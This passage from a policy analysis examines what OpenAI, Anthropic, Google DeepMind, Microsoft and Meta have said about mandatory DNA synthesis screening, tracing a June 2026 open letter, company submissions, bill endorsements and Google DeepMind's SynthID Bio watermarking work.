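News reports named different leaders. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned Altman, Amodei and Suleyman, while Mint's *Top AI CEOs Call for Law Protecting Against Biological Weapons* highlighted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Quartz (2026) named all four chief executives and Wang. Nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears on the list.

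All of these people signed the letter as individuals, and no company signed. The Congressional Research Service obscures this by describing the group as including "AI companies". Altman and Amodei run their companies, so their signatures come closest to a corporate position. Hassabis and Suleyman run AI divisions inside much larger companies, and Wang is responsible for AI at Meta. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign. The letter doesn't name a bill, so it can't show that even OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed one.

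FAI and IFP's list of signatories grew after publication, from 69 on 4 June to 88 in the version of 13 June. The 19 additions include Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, but FAI lists no new signatory from an AI developer.

### The rest of the coalition

The synthesis industry's signatures matter because its companies would have to obey the law. Four Twist Bioscience executives signed, including the chief executive, Emily Leproust, and James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board. Three executives from Ansa and one from ATUM also signed. By 13 June, the chief executive of Ribbon Bio and a scientist from Integrated DNA Technologies had signed too.

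Mint concluded that "substantial segments" of the industry support regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez concluded only that at least part of the industry welcomes it, which fits the list of signatories better. The institute's figures imply that about 50 American companies make gene-length DNA, and executives from only a handful signed. One signatory founded Aclid, a screening company that would gain customers from a mandate.

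The scientists include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, and Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt, who both later commented on the November policy. The former officials include Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the White House National Security Council, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army who now heads NTI, explained her decision the next day, calling mandatory screening a practical response to tools that are advancing faster than safeguards.

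The signatories who work on technology policy disagree most widely. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which disputes the idea that AI is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for stronger limits on technology companies. Alex Tabarrok is an economist at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets. Ben Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote of "unusual bedfellows" in a comment reproduced in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

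Such a broad group makes it harder to dismiss screening as the project of one company or political faction. But the letter's lack of detail probably helped bring the group together. The signatories didn't have to agree on penalties, how closely government should supervise providers, or who should pay, all of which legislators will have to settle.

### How the organisers and Congress used the letter

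The Institute for Progress, one of the letter's organisers, soon cited it in its guide as proof that mandatory screening has wide support, naming Altman and Baker as examples. Brooks hoped the letter would "spur progress on the Hill", and Mint reported that policy advocates saw the executives' backing as significant for the Cotton-Klobuchar bill's prospects.

Congress has not yet done what the signatories asked. The House passed the standards bill, H.R. 3029, less than seven weeks after the letter, but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The letter may have influenced H.R. 10197, which followed on 31 August, but the timing alone does not establish that.

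The Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress, discussed the letter in a briefing updated on 16 November. The briefing quotes the request for mandatory screening and lists acting on the signatories' proposals as one option for Congress. Other options include studying the industry's self-governance, evaluating the November policy or writing it into law, and leaving the matter to the executive branch. The briefing recommends none of them. It also discusses what the 120th Congress might consider. That Congress convenes in January 2027, after the signatories' deadline.

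## What has OpenAI said about mandatory screening?

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI backed a legal duty to screen by endorsing California's AB 1864, fourteen weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the June letter. In its two main earlier publications on biological risk, from June 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI presented better screening as worthwhile but didn't ask for a law. In September it still did not ask Congress for a federal mandate.

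It is unclear whether OpenAI took a position on the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill that would have made screening a federal requirement. The company's biosecurity publications from 2025 and 2026 don't mention the bill, but it had lapsed before any of them appeared, so the omission doesn't mean OpenAI took no position.

### The AI Action Plan submission of March 2025

When the White House collected ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a 15-page reply dated 13 March 2025. The reply, by Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president for global affairs, did not mention DNA synthesis.

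Lehane asked the government to give American AI companies tools and classified intelligence to counter national security risks that their models make worse, giving "cyber, CBRN" as examples. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and it is the only reference to biological weapons. He also proposed technical standards for testing and safeguarding the models. Neither request would affect companies that sell DNA.

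Lehane had room to mention screening. He covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, in enough detail to propose priority orders for gas turbines and changes to college savings plans. OpenAI also had a reason to raise screening then, because the first federal funding rule on it was due to take effect six weeks later and President Trump had already revoked the executive order behind the rule. If OpenAI considered screening urgent, it could have asked the new administration to keep the rule. The White House included screening in its July plan anyway, but didn't get the idea from OpenAI's reply.

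A call for compulsory rules for DNA companies would also have been hard to reconcile with the rest of the submission. Lehane wanted AI companies to cooperate with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis, and he complained that the states had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. But OpenAI could have supported the existing funding condition without much inconsistency, because it bound researchers with federal grants and not DNA companies.

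### The biology post of June 2025

OpenAI did raise screening three months later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post of 18 June. The post warned that OpenAI's next models would probably reach the "High" level of biological capability defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A High model could give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said its current models, including the reasoning model o3, were still below that level.

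Most of the post describes how OpenAI controls its own models. It trains them to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer only in general terms when a laboratory technique could be used for good or harm. Automated monitors block suspicious answers and can refer a case to human reviewers. OpenAI may then suspend the account or, in the worst cases, notify law enforcement.

OpenAI acknowledged that other organisations might not take the same precautions and that tools for making biological material were becoming easier to obtain. It also described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining, though not absolute, barrier to misuse. Biosecurity experts call DNA a material chokepoint for much the same reason.

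OpenAI wrote that government and business should strengthen society's defences outside AI models, which "could include strengthened nucleic acid synthesis screening (building on the recent Executive Order)". It listed screening alongside earlier detection of new pathogens, infrastructure that can withstand biological threats, and investment in new biosecurity technology.

The order was presumably the one on biological research that Trump had signed six weeks earlier. It required agencies to replace a screening framework that was a condition of federal funding, so the most natural way to build on the order was to tighten the rules for federally funded buyers. OpenAI didn't discuss private buyers. In the post, OpenAI therefore asked for better screening but not for a mandate.

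OpenAI was much firmer about its own products than about screening. It promised not to release a model rated High until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but it used the word "could" when discussing screening and gave no deadline.

OpenAI was more enthusiastic about new technology. It announced a biodefence summit for July 2025, where government researchers and non-governmental organisations would discuss the risks and how its models could speed up defensive research. It also predicted that AI and biosecurity would produce new start-ups attractive to investors, and promised to help bring this about.

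### The biodefence programme of 2026

OpenAI later applied this approach to DNA screening. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May offered selected developers sponsored access to the model for biodefence work. One of the first developers selected was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening software for DNA orders, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

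Fourth Eon tries to identify dangerous DNA by its function, so it can also detect new designs that list-based screening may miss. Gary Abel, its chief scientist, said the company would test GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse a sequence and write a detailed threat assessment. If the assessments prove reliable, they could reduce the time experts spend on flagged orders.

In its announcement, OpenAI supported better voluntary screening but did not call for a law requiring providers to screen orders. Better software can help providers screen, but they can choose not to use it.

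In the first days of June, OpenAI published two policy papers, and several of its senior staff signed the open letter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal AI law, came first, on 2 June. In it, OpenAI asked policymakers to invest in AI-enabled biodefence and in rapid response systems to limit the harm from misuse, whatever the source of the threat. The open letter, which FAI co-organised, followed late on 3 June.

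On 4 June OpenAI launched its own biodefence action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan has five parts:

- giving trusted institutions access to OpenAI's biology models
- developing medical countermeasures faster
- detecting threats earlier
- improving diagnosis, preparedness and response
- measuring the risks and benefits of AI in biology

DNA synthesis screening isn't among the five. It appears once, in the background section, where OpenAI gives "improving synthesis screening and supply chain resilience" as examples of building a broader biodefence ecosystem. The company doesn't explain what needs improving or who should do it.

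OpenAI also wanted governments to pay for testing facilities, modernise procurement, support manufacturing capacity and identify the most important threats. These suggestions did not include a legal duty on DNA providers to screen orders, though one would have fitted easily among them. OpenAI cited Trump's 2025 order on biological research, but only to define the dangerous gain-of-function research (work that can make pathogens more harmful) for which it would not approve the use of its models.

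Altman had signed the letter asking Congress to require screening, but the biodefence plan OpenAI published a day later neither repeated the request nor mentioned the letter. The two documents don't conflict. Most of the plan is about what OpenAI's models can do for defenders, and different people may have prepared it on a different schedule, which may explain the omission. Still, the plan set out OpenAI's own biodefence policy without including mandatory screening, so Altman's signature is poor evidence that the company had adopted the letter's request.

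### The endorsement of September 2026

OpenAI took a firmer position on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that the company was "formally endorsing" four California bills, including AB 1864. Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the bill would make DNA providers and benchtop manufacturers follow federal screening standards, which he called "an important physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats".

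This was a corporate endorsement of a specific mandate, so it was a stronger commitment than the signatures on the June letter. OpenAI's earlier biosecurity posts and its AI Action Plan submission do not call for a mandate. OpenAI may have called for one earlier elsewhere, for instance in an executive's testimony to Congress, so 9 September is the latest possible date for its first call.

The endorsement came after the legislature had passed all four bills and they were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. By then, OpenAI could only encourage him to sign AB 1864, not influence its terms or help it through a committee. Newsom signed two of the other bills, on independent assessment and auditing of AI systems, on the day of the endorsement, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). He signed AB 1864 three weeks later. OpenAI's support may have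 helped, but the bill had unanimous backing in the Assembly and may not have needed it.

OpenAI endorsed the bill's finished text and so also accepted its weak verification. Lehane referred to "federal screening standards" without mentioning that the bill is tied to the September 2024 framework, as the California Legislature's analysis spelled out. The White House had ordered a replacement for that framework sixteen months before the endorsement, so OpenAI could have foreseen that the bill would not match federal policy. In June 2025, OpenAI had wanted screening to build on that order.

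The 2024 framework is also less ambitious than the technology OpenAI was supporting. A provider could comply with the framework's "best match" test in California without using anything like Fourth Eon's software.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently. That is a reasonable basis for backing AB 1864, since an imperfect screening requirement offers more protection than none. OpenAI would have helped legislators more if it had also explained what it would change in a federal version.

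Lehane made a narrower case for screening than the June letter did. He presented AB 1864 as an AI safety measure, alongside bills on AI auditors and chatbots for children. The letter's signatories had argued that screening was worthwhile whatever one thought about AI. His argument may persuade legislators who are worried about AI, but it gives less reason to act to those who doubt that AI makes biological attacks more likely.

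Lehane also did not make the letter's main request. He wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the most capable AI models before it adjourned, but he didn't mention S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, or ask Congress to require DNA screening. He wrote that the four California bills could build momentum for federal action, which suggests that OpenAI would welcome a national screening law. Six days later OpenAI endorsed three federal biology bills, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* does not list S. 3741 among them.

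### Did OpenAI's requests follow its risk ratings?

A High rating strengthens the case for screening. If a model can help a novice work out how to make a biological weapon, obtaining the material becomes a more important obstacle. OpenAI might therefore have asked for stricter screening as its models' ratings rose. The table lists its requests alongside the ratings at the time.

| Date | OpenAI document | Had OpenAI treated a model as High in biology? | Request on screening |
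|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | AI Action Plan submission | No | None |
| 18 June 2025 | Post on future biological capabilities | No, but it expected to soon | Stronger screening, as one possible measure |
| May 2026 | Rosalind Biodefense announcement | Yes, since July 2025 | None, though OpenAI supports a screening developer |
| 4 June 2026 | Biodefence action plan | Yes | Better screening, with no method given |
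| 9 September 2026 | Endorsement of AB 1864 | Yes | A state mandate |

The first change fits this expectation, because OpenAI brought up screening in the same post where it warned that High models were coming. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, and activated additional safeguards for it.

Almost eleven months later, OpenAI asked for no more on screening in its biodefence plan than it had in its June 2025 post, and arguably asked for less, since it no longer connected screening with any government policy. It endorsed a mandate about fourteen months after it first treated a model as High, so the rating alone can't explain the decision.

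The Preparedness Framework may help explain the delay. As OpenAI describes it, a rating leads to decisions about the model itself, such as postponing its release, limiting who can use it or turning off some features. The framework doesn't commit the company to seek new laws, so OpenAI could follow it without asking legislators for anything.

Lehane gave a different reason for the September endorsements. He wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four bills in the past, but had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He didn't identify those bills, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had changed its mind about AB 1864 or had not considered it before. He pointed to the company's new model, Astra, and to the growing use of AI in AI research, but cited no new biological rating.

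The ratings are also only a rough guide to the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would build a biological weapon. Waiting for a particular rating before asking for screening is therefore unwise, because screening would still offer some protection if OpenAI had underestimated how dangerous its models are.

The timing of OpenAI's requests fits government action better than it fits the ratings. The company suggested stronger screening six weeks after the president ordered new rules, and it backed a mandate twenty days after the California Assembly approved one. Both times OpenAI supported a step that officials had already taken rather than proposing its own, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

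## What has Anthropic said about mandatory screening?

Anthropic warned Congress about AI and biological weapons in July 2023, but it did not ask for DNA screening in that testimony or in its March 2025 AI Action Plan submission. Instead, it asked the government to test AI models and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the June 2026 letter calling for a screening mandate as an individual, not on the company's behalf.

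### Amodei's testimony of July 2023

Amodei testified as Anthropic's chief executive before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. He presented his recommendations as the company's, so they count as company policy.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that search engines and textbooks don't provide. The AI systems of 2023 could supply part of that expertise, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, AI systems would supply all of it within two or three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

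Anthropic had trained its model, Claude, to be less likely to answer harmful requests, and had built systems to catch users who broke its rules. Amodei did not think these measures were enough, because someone could build another model, steal one, or adapt one that a developer had released for anyone to download. He explained at the hearing that an open release is hard to undo because once other people have their own copies, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, change the model they use or cut them off.

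This is a good argument for DNA screening, which works whichever model the customer used, but Amodei drew different conclusions from it. He asked Congress to:

- secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers
- make new models pass safety tests before release, with biology and other national security risks as the top priority
- fund research on how to measure what models can do

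According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Dario Amodei told Senator Josh Hawley that AI production had "certain bottlenecks", such as chips and the equipment for making them. Biosecurity experts describe synthetic DNA in much the same way. But someone needs chips to train a dangerous model and DNA to make a virus, so controls on chips do little to stop a person who uses an existing model.

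Amodei had two clear chances to raise other measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, asked about countermeasures to several dangers, including an AI system developing a pandemic virus. Amodei answered that measuring the risk had to come first, because regulation without measurement would be "a rubber stamp". Hawley later asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Amodei again chose testing and auditing, which he wanted in place by 2025 or 2026 because of the biological risk.

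His order of priorities is open to question. He said the science of testing AI models was at a very early stage. Software for screening DNA orders had existed since the mid-2000s, so Congress could have required providers to use it while researchers were still working out how to test models.

The hearing was about principles for regulating AI, and no senator asked Amodei about DNA orders. His omission shows that screening was not among Anthropic's main requests in 2023, but it doesn't show that the company doubted its value. He doesn't seem to have added anything to the record afterwards. Blumenthal left it open for two weeks for senators' written questions, but the contents list of the printed record includes no written answers from any witness.

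### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

When Amodei testified, he didn't mention the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a screening bill already in Congress, or a bill to assess the biosecurity risks of AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had welcomed both bills six days earlier in *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023).

He may have had little reason to. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was new and had gone to the Senate's health committee, not the committee he was addressing. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who co-sponsored a screening mandate two and a half years later, questioned him, but about scams that use AI to imitate a relative's voice.

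The act lapsed in January 2025, two months before Anthropic's next major submission. Anthropic could have taken a position on it during the intervening year and a half, so the act's absence from these two documents is not evidence that the company opposed or ignored it.

### The AI Action Plan submission of March 2025

Anthropic (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas on 6 March, a week before OpenAI did. Its first recommendation was that the government learn to test powerful AI models for national security risks. Unlike OpenAI, it made biological weapons a large part of its argument.

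Anthropic cited evidence from two models. Its own tests had shown that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was becoming more capable of supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with American and British government institutes had confirmed this. Anthropic had also tested R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek distributed freely online. R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but it worried about later models released in the same way.

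Anthropic concluded that the government should keep its AI Safety Institute, have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop tests, and hire people who understood both AI and national security. With these measures, officials could find out how dangerous a model was, but they could not take it back from someone who had already downloaded it. A DNA provider that screened orders would still have a chance to stop that person from getting dangerous DNA, so the R1 result supports screening at least as well as it supports testing.

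The table compares Anthropic's main requests in the two documents.

| Subject | July 2023 testimony | March 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Compulsory tests that models must pass before release | Government capacity to test; compulsory tests for developers if there is evidence of critical risks |
| Chips | Secure the supply chain | Stricter export controls, with more money to enforce them |
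| Security at AI companies | Strict cybersecurity standards | Shared intelligence, faster security clearances and new NIST standards |
| Other requests | Public funding for research on measuring AI | More electricity, wider government use of AI and better economic data |
| DNA synthesis screening | None | None |

In its ten-page reply, Anthropic discussed biological weapons but did not ask for mandatory screening of DNA orders. It did ask for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and for questions about AI in a Census Bureau survey of how Americans spend their time. The first federal funding rule on screening was only weeks away, as it was when OpenAI replied, and Anthropic could easily have added a sentence supporting it.

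Anthropic probably left screening out because it wrote mainly about things that AI companies build, buy or sell, such as chips, electricity and government contracts. That would also explain why OpenAI left it out, while the White House, which had to consider biosecurity more broadly, put it in the final plan.

The omission is even harder to excuse than the one in 2023. The White House had asked an open question, and Anthropic had by then found that its model was improving in the area it was worried about. The company was also willing to ask for controls on a physical product. It wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in some countries could order without a review, because it thought unreviewed orders posed a smuggling risk. It also argued that export controls work only if the Commerce Department has enough money to enforce them.

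Anthropic made both points in 2025, but only about chips. They also apply to DNA, where buyers can split their orders and a law without inspections achieves little.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Amodei published a long essay under his own name, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026, three days before Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei thinks humanity is now entering that stage with AI.

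Amodei published the essay, which is about 20,000 words long, on his personal blog, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine noted that not all of it was new, since he had been warning for years that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. He gave this warning in his 2023 testimony.

A post on Dario Amodei's blog, like a signature on an open letter, does not commit Anthropic, but his essays may indicate where its policy is going. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic cited an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, for a fuller account of the powerful AI it expected. Ideas from the essays become company policy when Anthropic adopts them in its own documents, as it did in that submission.

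### The June 2026 letter and after

The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Amodei among the signatories of the June 2026 letter. His signature shows that he favoured a mandate by then, but he may well have said so earlier, in the January essay or elsewhere.

Neither the testimony, the submission nor the signature is a company endorsement like the one OpenAI gave AB 1864. Anthropic may have called for mandatory screening itself in another document or through staff who testified to Congress after 2023. The fairest reading of the three is that Anthropic's chief executive backs a mandate and that, until at least March 2025, screening was not a priority in the company's main requests to the federal government.

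On 10 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's endorsement, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. In the commentary *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) argues that the cases expose gaps in DNA screening and in the rules on AI and risky research. She points out that no law required Anthropic to block the conversations, as it did. The conclusion about DNA screening is Gounder's and is not a request from Anthropic.

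The cases also suggest a limit of screening. Much of the debate is about novices, whom a provider may turn away because they have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. A working scientist is more likely to pass a customer check, and the provider then has to recognise the sequence as dangerous and ask what it is for.

### From knowledge to materials

In 2023 Amodei told senators that scarce expertise was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". If AI makes that expertise common, safety depends more on the other obstacles, including the difficulty of obtaining the material. This argument connects Anthropic's research on its models to a law on DNA orders. Anthropic did not make the argument in 2023 or 2025, but the signatories of the June 2026 letter did, in the text that FAI published.

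The argument works only if the material is hard to get in other ways. It therefore supports mandatory over voluntary screening, especially as an AI model that is good at planning might help a buyer find a provider that doesn't screen. It also supports a mandate that covers benchtop synthesizers.

Anthropic's forecasts make DNA synthesizers more important. In its 2025 submission, the company expected that powerful AI could arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027 and would be able to control laboratory equipment through digital connections. Attackers also need laboratory skill, but they would need less of it if AI systems could run the equipment. A synthesizer that blocks unauthorized jobs, as the November 2026 federal policy requires of new machines, would then be a useful safeguard whether a person or an AI system was operating it.

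One objection is that all this rests on predictions, and Amodei's record on timing is hard to judge. The two-to-three-year period he gave in 2023 ended in July 2026. In June 2026, he signed a letter that described the evidence about present-day threats as mixed. This does not refute his forecast, because he described a risk and assumed that developers would take no precautions, and Anthropic and others have since added safeguards. But legislators who were unsure about his forecast in 2023 could reasonably still be unsure.

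Doubt about how much AI helps attackers weakens the case for screening less than it weakens the case for testing models. If that help turns out to be small, developers will have spent time and money on compulsory model tests for a small gain in biosecurity, but a screening law would still make it harder for a trained biologist to order a dangerous virus.

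## What have Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the companies that did not sign said?

Microsoft and Google DeepMind have gone further than the executives who signed the June 2026 letter, which named no bill. Both companies have publicly backed S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, Microsoft on 4 June 2026 and Google DeepMind on 16 July. S. 3741 is much stricter than the California law that OpenAI endorsed in September, under which DNA companies declare their own compliance.

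Meta has committed itself less. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed the letter, but in its long 2024 submission on open AI models the company did not mention DNA synthesis and argued against new binding law on AI.

### Google DeepMind

Google sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025, the same date as OpenAI's reply. Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not mention DNA synthesis or screening. It refers to biological weapons only as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google wanted the government to encourage research on those risks with the national laboratories and to maintain its own ability to test AI models for them.

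Most of Google's reply to the White House concerned other subjects, such as electricity for data centres, export controls and the use of copyrighted material in training. Google complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and included a long paragraph on patents that the patent office had granted by mistake. Anthropic had replied a week earlier. Three leading developers gave the White House their priorities within eight days, and none asked for DNA screening.

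A screening law would have fit Google's general view of regulation. Google argued that rules should address particular uses, build on a sector's existing regulation, and make whoever has the most control over a step responsible for it. It was writing about AI products, but the same reasoning would make the DNA provider responsible, because the provider has the most control over whether a dangerous sequence becomes a molecule.

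On 16 July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a post on biological threats jointly with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Demis Hassabis also founded. According to AI News (2026), the post's recommendations to American policymakers include mandatory screening through S. 3741. Hassabis had signed the June letter as an individual six weeks earlier, but the July post carries both companies' names and so represents a corporate position. It doesn't necessarily commit the rest of Google.

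The companies grouped their recommendations under three aims, and screening is one request among many.

| Aim | Bills that Google DeepMind supports | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741); AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907); SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | A federal safety framework for frontier AI |
| Detect outbreaks | America's Living Library Act (S. 4023) | Genetic sequencing of samples from transport hubs and crowded areas; more public research on early warning |
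| Respond to them | Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770) | Factories kept ready for emergencies; clinical trial networks arranged in advance; faster approval of treatments |

Google DeepMind's choice of bill is informative, even though a company gives up little by adding one to a list this long, which AI News calls a policy wishlist. The bill would bind every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers. A developer that wanted to look supportive without burdening anyone could have picked the voluntary standards bill, H.R. 3029, which was four days from passing the House. H.R. 3029 isn't among the bills that AI News lists.

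Google DeepMind's reasons are partly about its own products. It tries to work out who might misuse Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, and which obstacles now stop them. It then uses expert testers and randomised trials to judge whether Gemini would help someone overcome those obstacles. Gemini's refusals can't stop a person who gets the same help elsewhere, but screening is still an obstacle for that person.

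### Google DeepMind's watermark for designed proteins

Google DeepMind also thinks that current screening is becoming less reliable, because AI can help someone design DNA that works much like a dangerous pathogen's without closely matching any listed sequence. In July it described two possible remedies. One is software that could predict from a new sequence whether its product would be harmful, which the company considers an unsolved technical problem. The other is to watermark biological designs that come from AI models, as Google already does with AI-generated images and text.

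On 30 September, *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced methods for watermarking biological designs. Pushmeet Kohli had signed the June letter. Help Net Security's *Google’s SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) explains that the methods can hide a signature in the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein or in the atomic coordinates of a predicted three-dimensional structure. A DNA order contains a sequence but no coordinates, so the sequence watermark matters more to a provider.

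The watermark is meant to help screeners with unfamiliar orders. They could once assume that a sequence unlike anything in the databases came from an uncatalogued natural organism. Now it may be an AI design, and checking it by hand can delay research. Providers could use the watermark to confirm automatically that the design came from a trusted model with its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind first had to show that the signature doesn't make the protein work less well. Its researchers used their design method, AlphaProteo, with a watermarking version of ProteinMPNN, a common tool for generating protein sequences. They designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, for three targets, including part of the coronavirus spike protein. In laboratory tests, the watermarked designs bound their targets as often and as tightly as unmarked ones. Their sequences were also as varied.

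The researchers retrained a small part of AlphaFold 3 so that every structure it predicts carries the signature, and the model stayed as accurate as before. With partners at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, they have also marked the genome of an AI-designed virus that infects bacteria, and early tests suggest that the virus still works.

These results show that a marked protein can do its job, but whether a provider could safely relax its checks on a marked order depends on how hard the signature is to fake. Google DeepMind lists resistance to deliberate tampering as a problem it has yet to solve. For images, the usual worry is that someone will remove a watermark. In DNA screening, removing it gains an attacker little, because the order becomes unfamiliar again and goes to a human reviewer. Adding a false signature to a dangerous design would be worse, since the provider might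 then approve the order without that review. Google DeepMind is publishing its code and releasing model weights to researchers, which will let outsiders look for such weaknesses but may also help a forger.

The watermark also can't replace a mandate. A provider that doesn't screen orders has no reason to look for a watermark, and an attacker can design a protein with a tool that doesn't add one. Under the November 2026 federal policy, certified suppliers will have to screen watermarked orders like any others. A watermark could at most help them decide what to do with an order they are unsure about.

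Google DeepMind presents SynthID Bio, its watermarking method, as one layer alongside safeguards in AI models and checks on customers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who gave early comments on the research, calls watermarking a promising addition that could strengthen screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio as a technical proof of concept. The "sandbox" in S. 3741 would give Google DeepMind somewhere to develop the idea further.

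### Microsoft

Microsoft published its position in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* on 4 June 2026, while news of the open letter was still spreading. The company says that most screening is voluntary and uneven, and that no universal rule requires providers to screen every order to the same level. It describes S. 3741, including the bill's mandatory checks on orders outside federally funded research, and says it "strongly supports efforts like this".

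It is fair to call Microsoft's post an endorsement because it names the bill and credits it with advancing the company's goal, though the phrase "efforts like this" leaves Microsoft some room to object to particular clauses later. The post came six weeks before Google DeepMind's and three months before OpenAI backed the California law. Since Microsoft has stated its own position, the signatures of Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Horvitz are less important as evidence.

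Microsoft argues that several technologies, used together, might let a person with little experience get from an idea to a finished design, and then to an order with a DNA company, without mastering any of the steps. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain and plan technical work. Specialised tools, many of them free to download, predict protein structures and design new proteins. Automated laboratories can carry out experiments. AI agents can now link all of these into one process, and each advance makes the others easier to use.

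This argument is broader than the one about chatbots advising novices. A developer can make its chatbot refuse a request, but nobody can recall a protein-design program that thousands of biologists have already downloaded. Microsoft concludes that policymakers should look for several points of control besides the most advanced AI models. It considers DNA providers one of the best because they are often the ones that turn a digital design into physical material.

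The company's own research supports the case. A 2025 Microsoft study led by Horvitz found that AI tools could design toxins that existing screening failed to detect, according to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* dates the company's interest in the problem to late 2023, when its researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity.

Microsoft wants the industry to maintain screening software the way companies maintain computer security. Friendly experts would attack the system and report what they find in confidence, and providers would quickly install the fixes. S. 3741 partly fits this approach because it includes test orders and a fast procedure for adding new dangers to the list. But Commerce would have to review the wider rules only every two years. If AI design tools change as quickly as Microsoft expects, many problems could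 arise between reviews. Microsoft doesn't propose a shorter interval or any other change to the bill.

It also doesn't ask for recordkeeping, which Suleyman and Horvitz supported by signing the letter but S. 3741 doesn't require. Microsoft could have supported the bill and asked the sponsors to add a recordkeeping requirement. Records would be particularly useful against the threat Microsoft's researchers studied, because a design that the screening software misses today might be recognisable a year later, when the software has improved.

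Microsoft overstates two points. It writes that stronger screening would not "restrict legitimate research", but a scientist whose harmless order resembles a pathogen may still wait while someone reviews it. S. 3741 offers trusted institutions faster review for that reason. The delays may be justified, but they are still a burden on research. Microsoft also describes a "durable consensus" across the Biden and Trump administrations. Both favoured screening, but when Microsoft published its post, the Trump administration was ten months late in replacing the Biden framework. The gap between agreeing on screening and requiring it is a better argument for a statute than the consensus is.

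### Meta

Meta has a particular reason to care about barriers outside the AI model, because it has released models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of such releases. Meta could have defended open release and supported screening by replying that a person who learns from an open model how to make a virus still has to obtain the DNA.

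In comments from March 2024, Meta (2024) relied on what researchers call marginal risk, the extra danger that an open model creates beyond what existing technology and closed models already allow. Its main example was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. AI can write these emails, but they cause harm only when somebody acts on them. Meta concluded that the best defences are those that protect the recipients, such as more secure logins, and that limiting access to AI models would achieve little.

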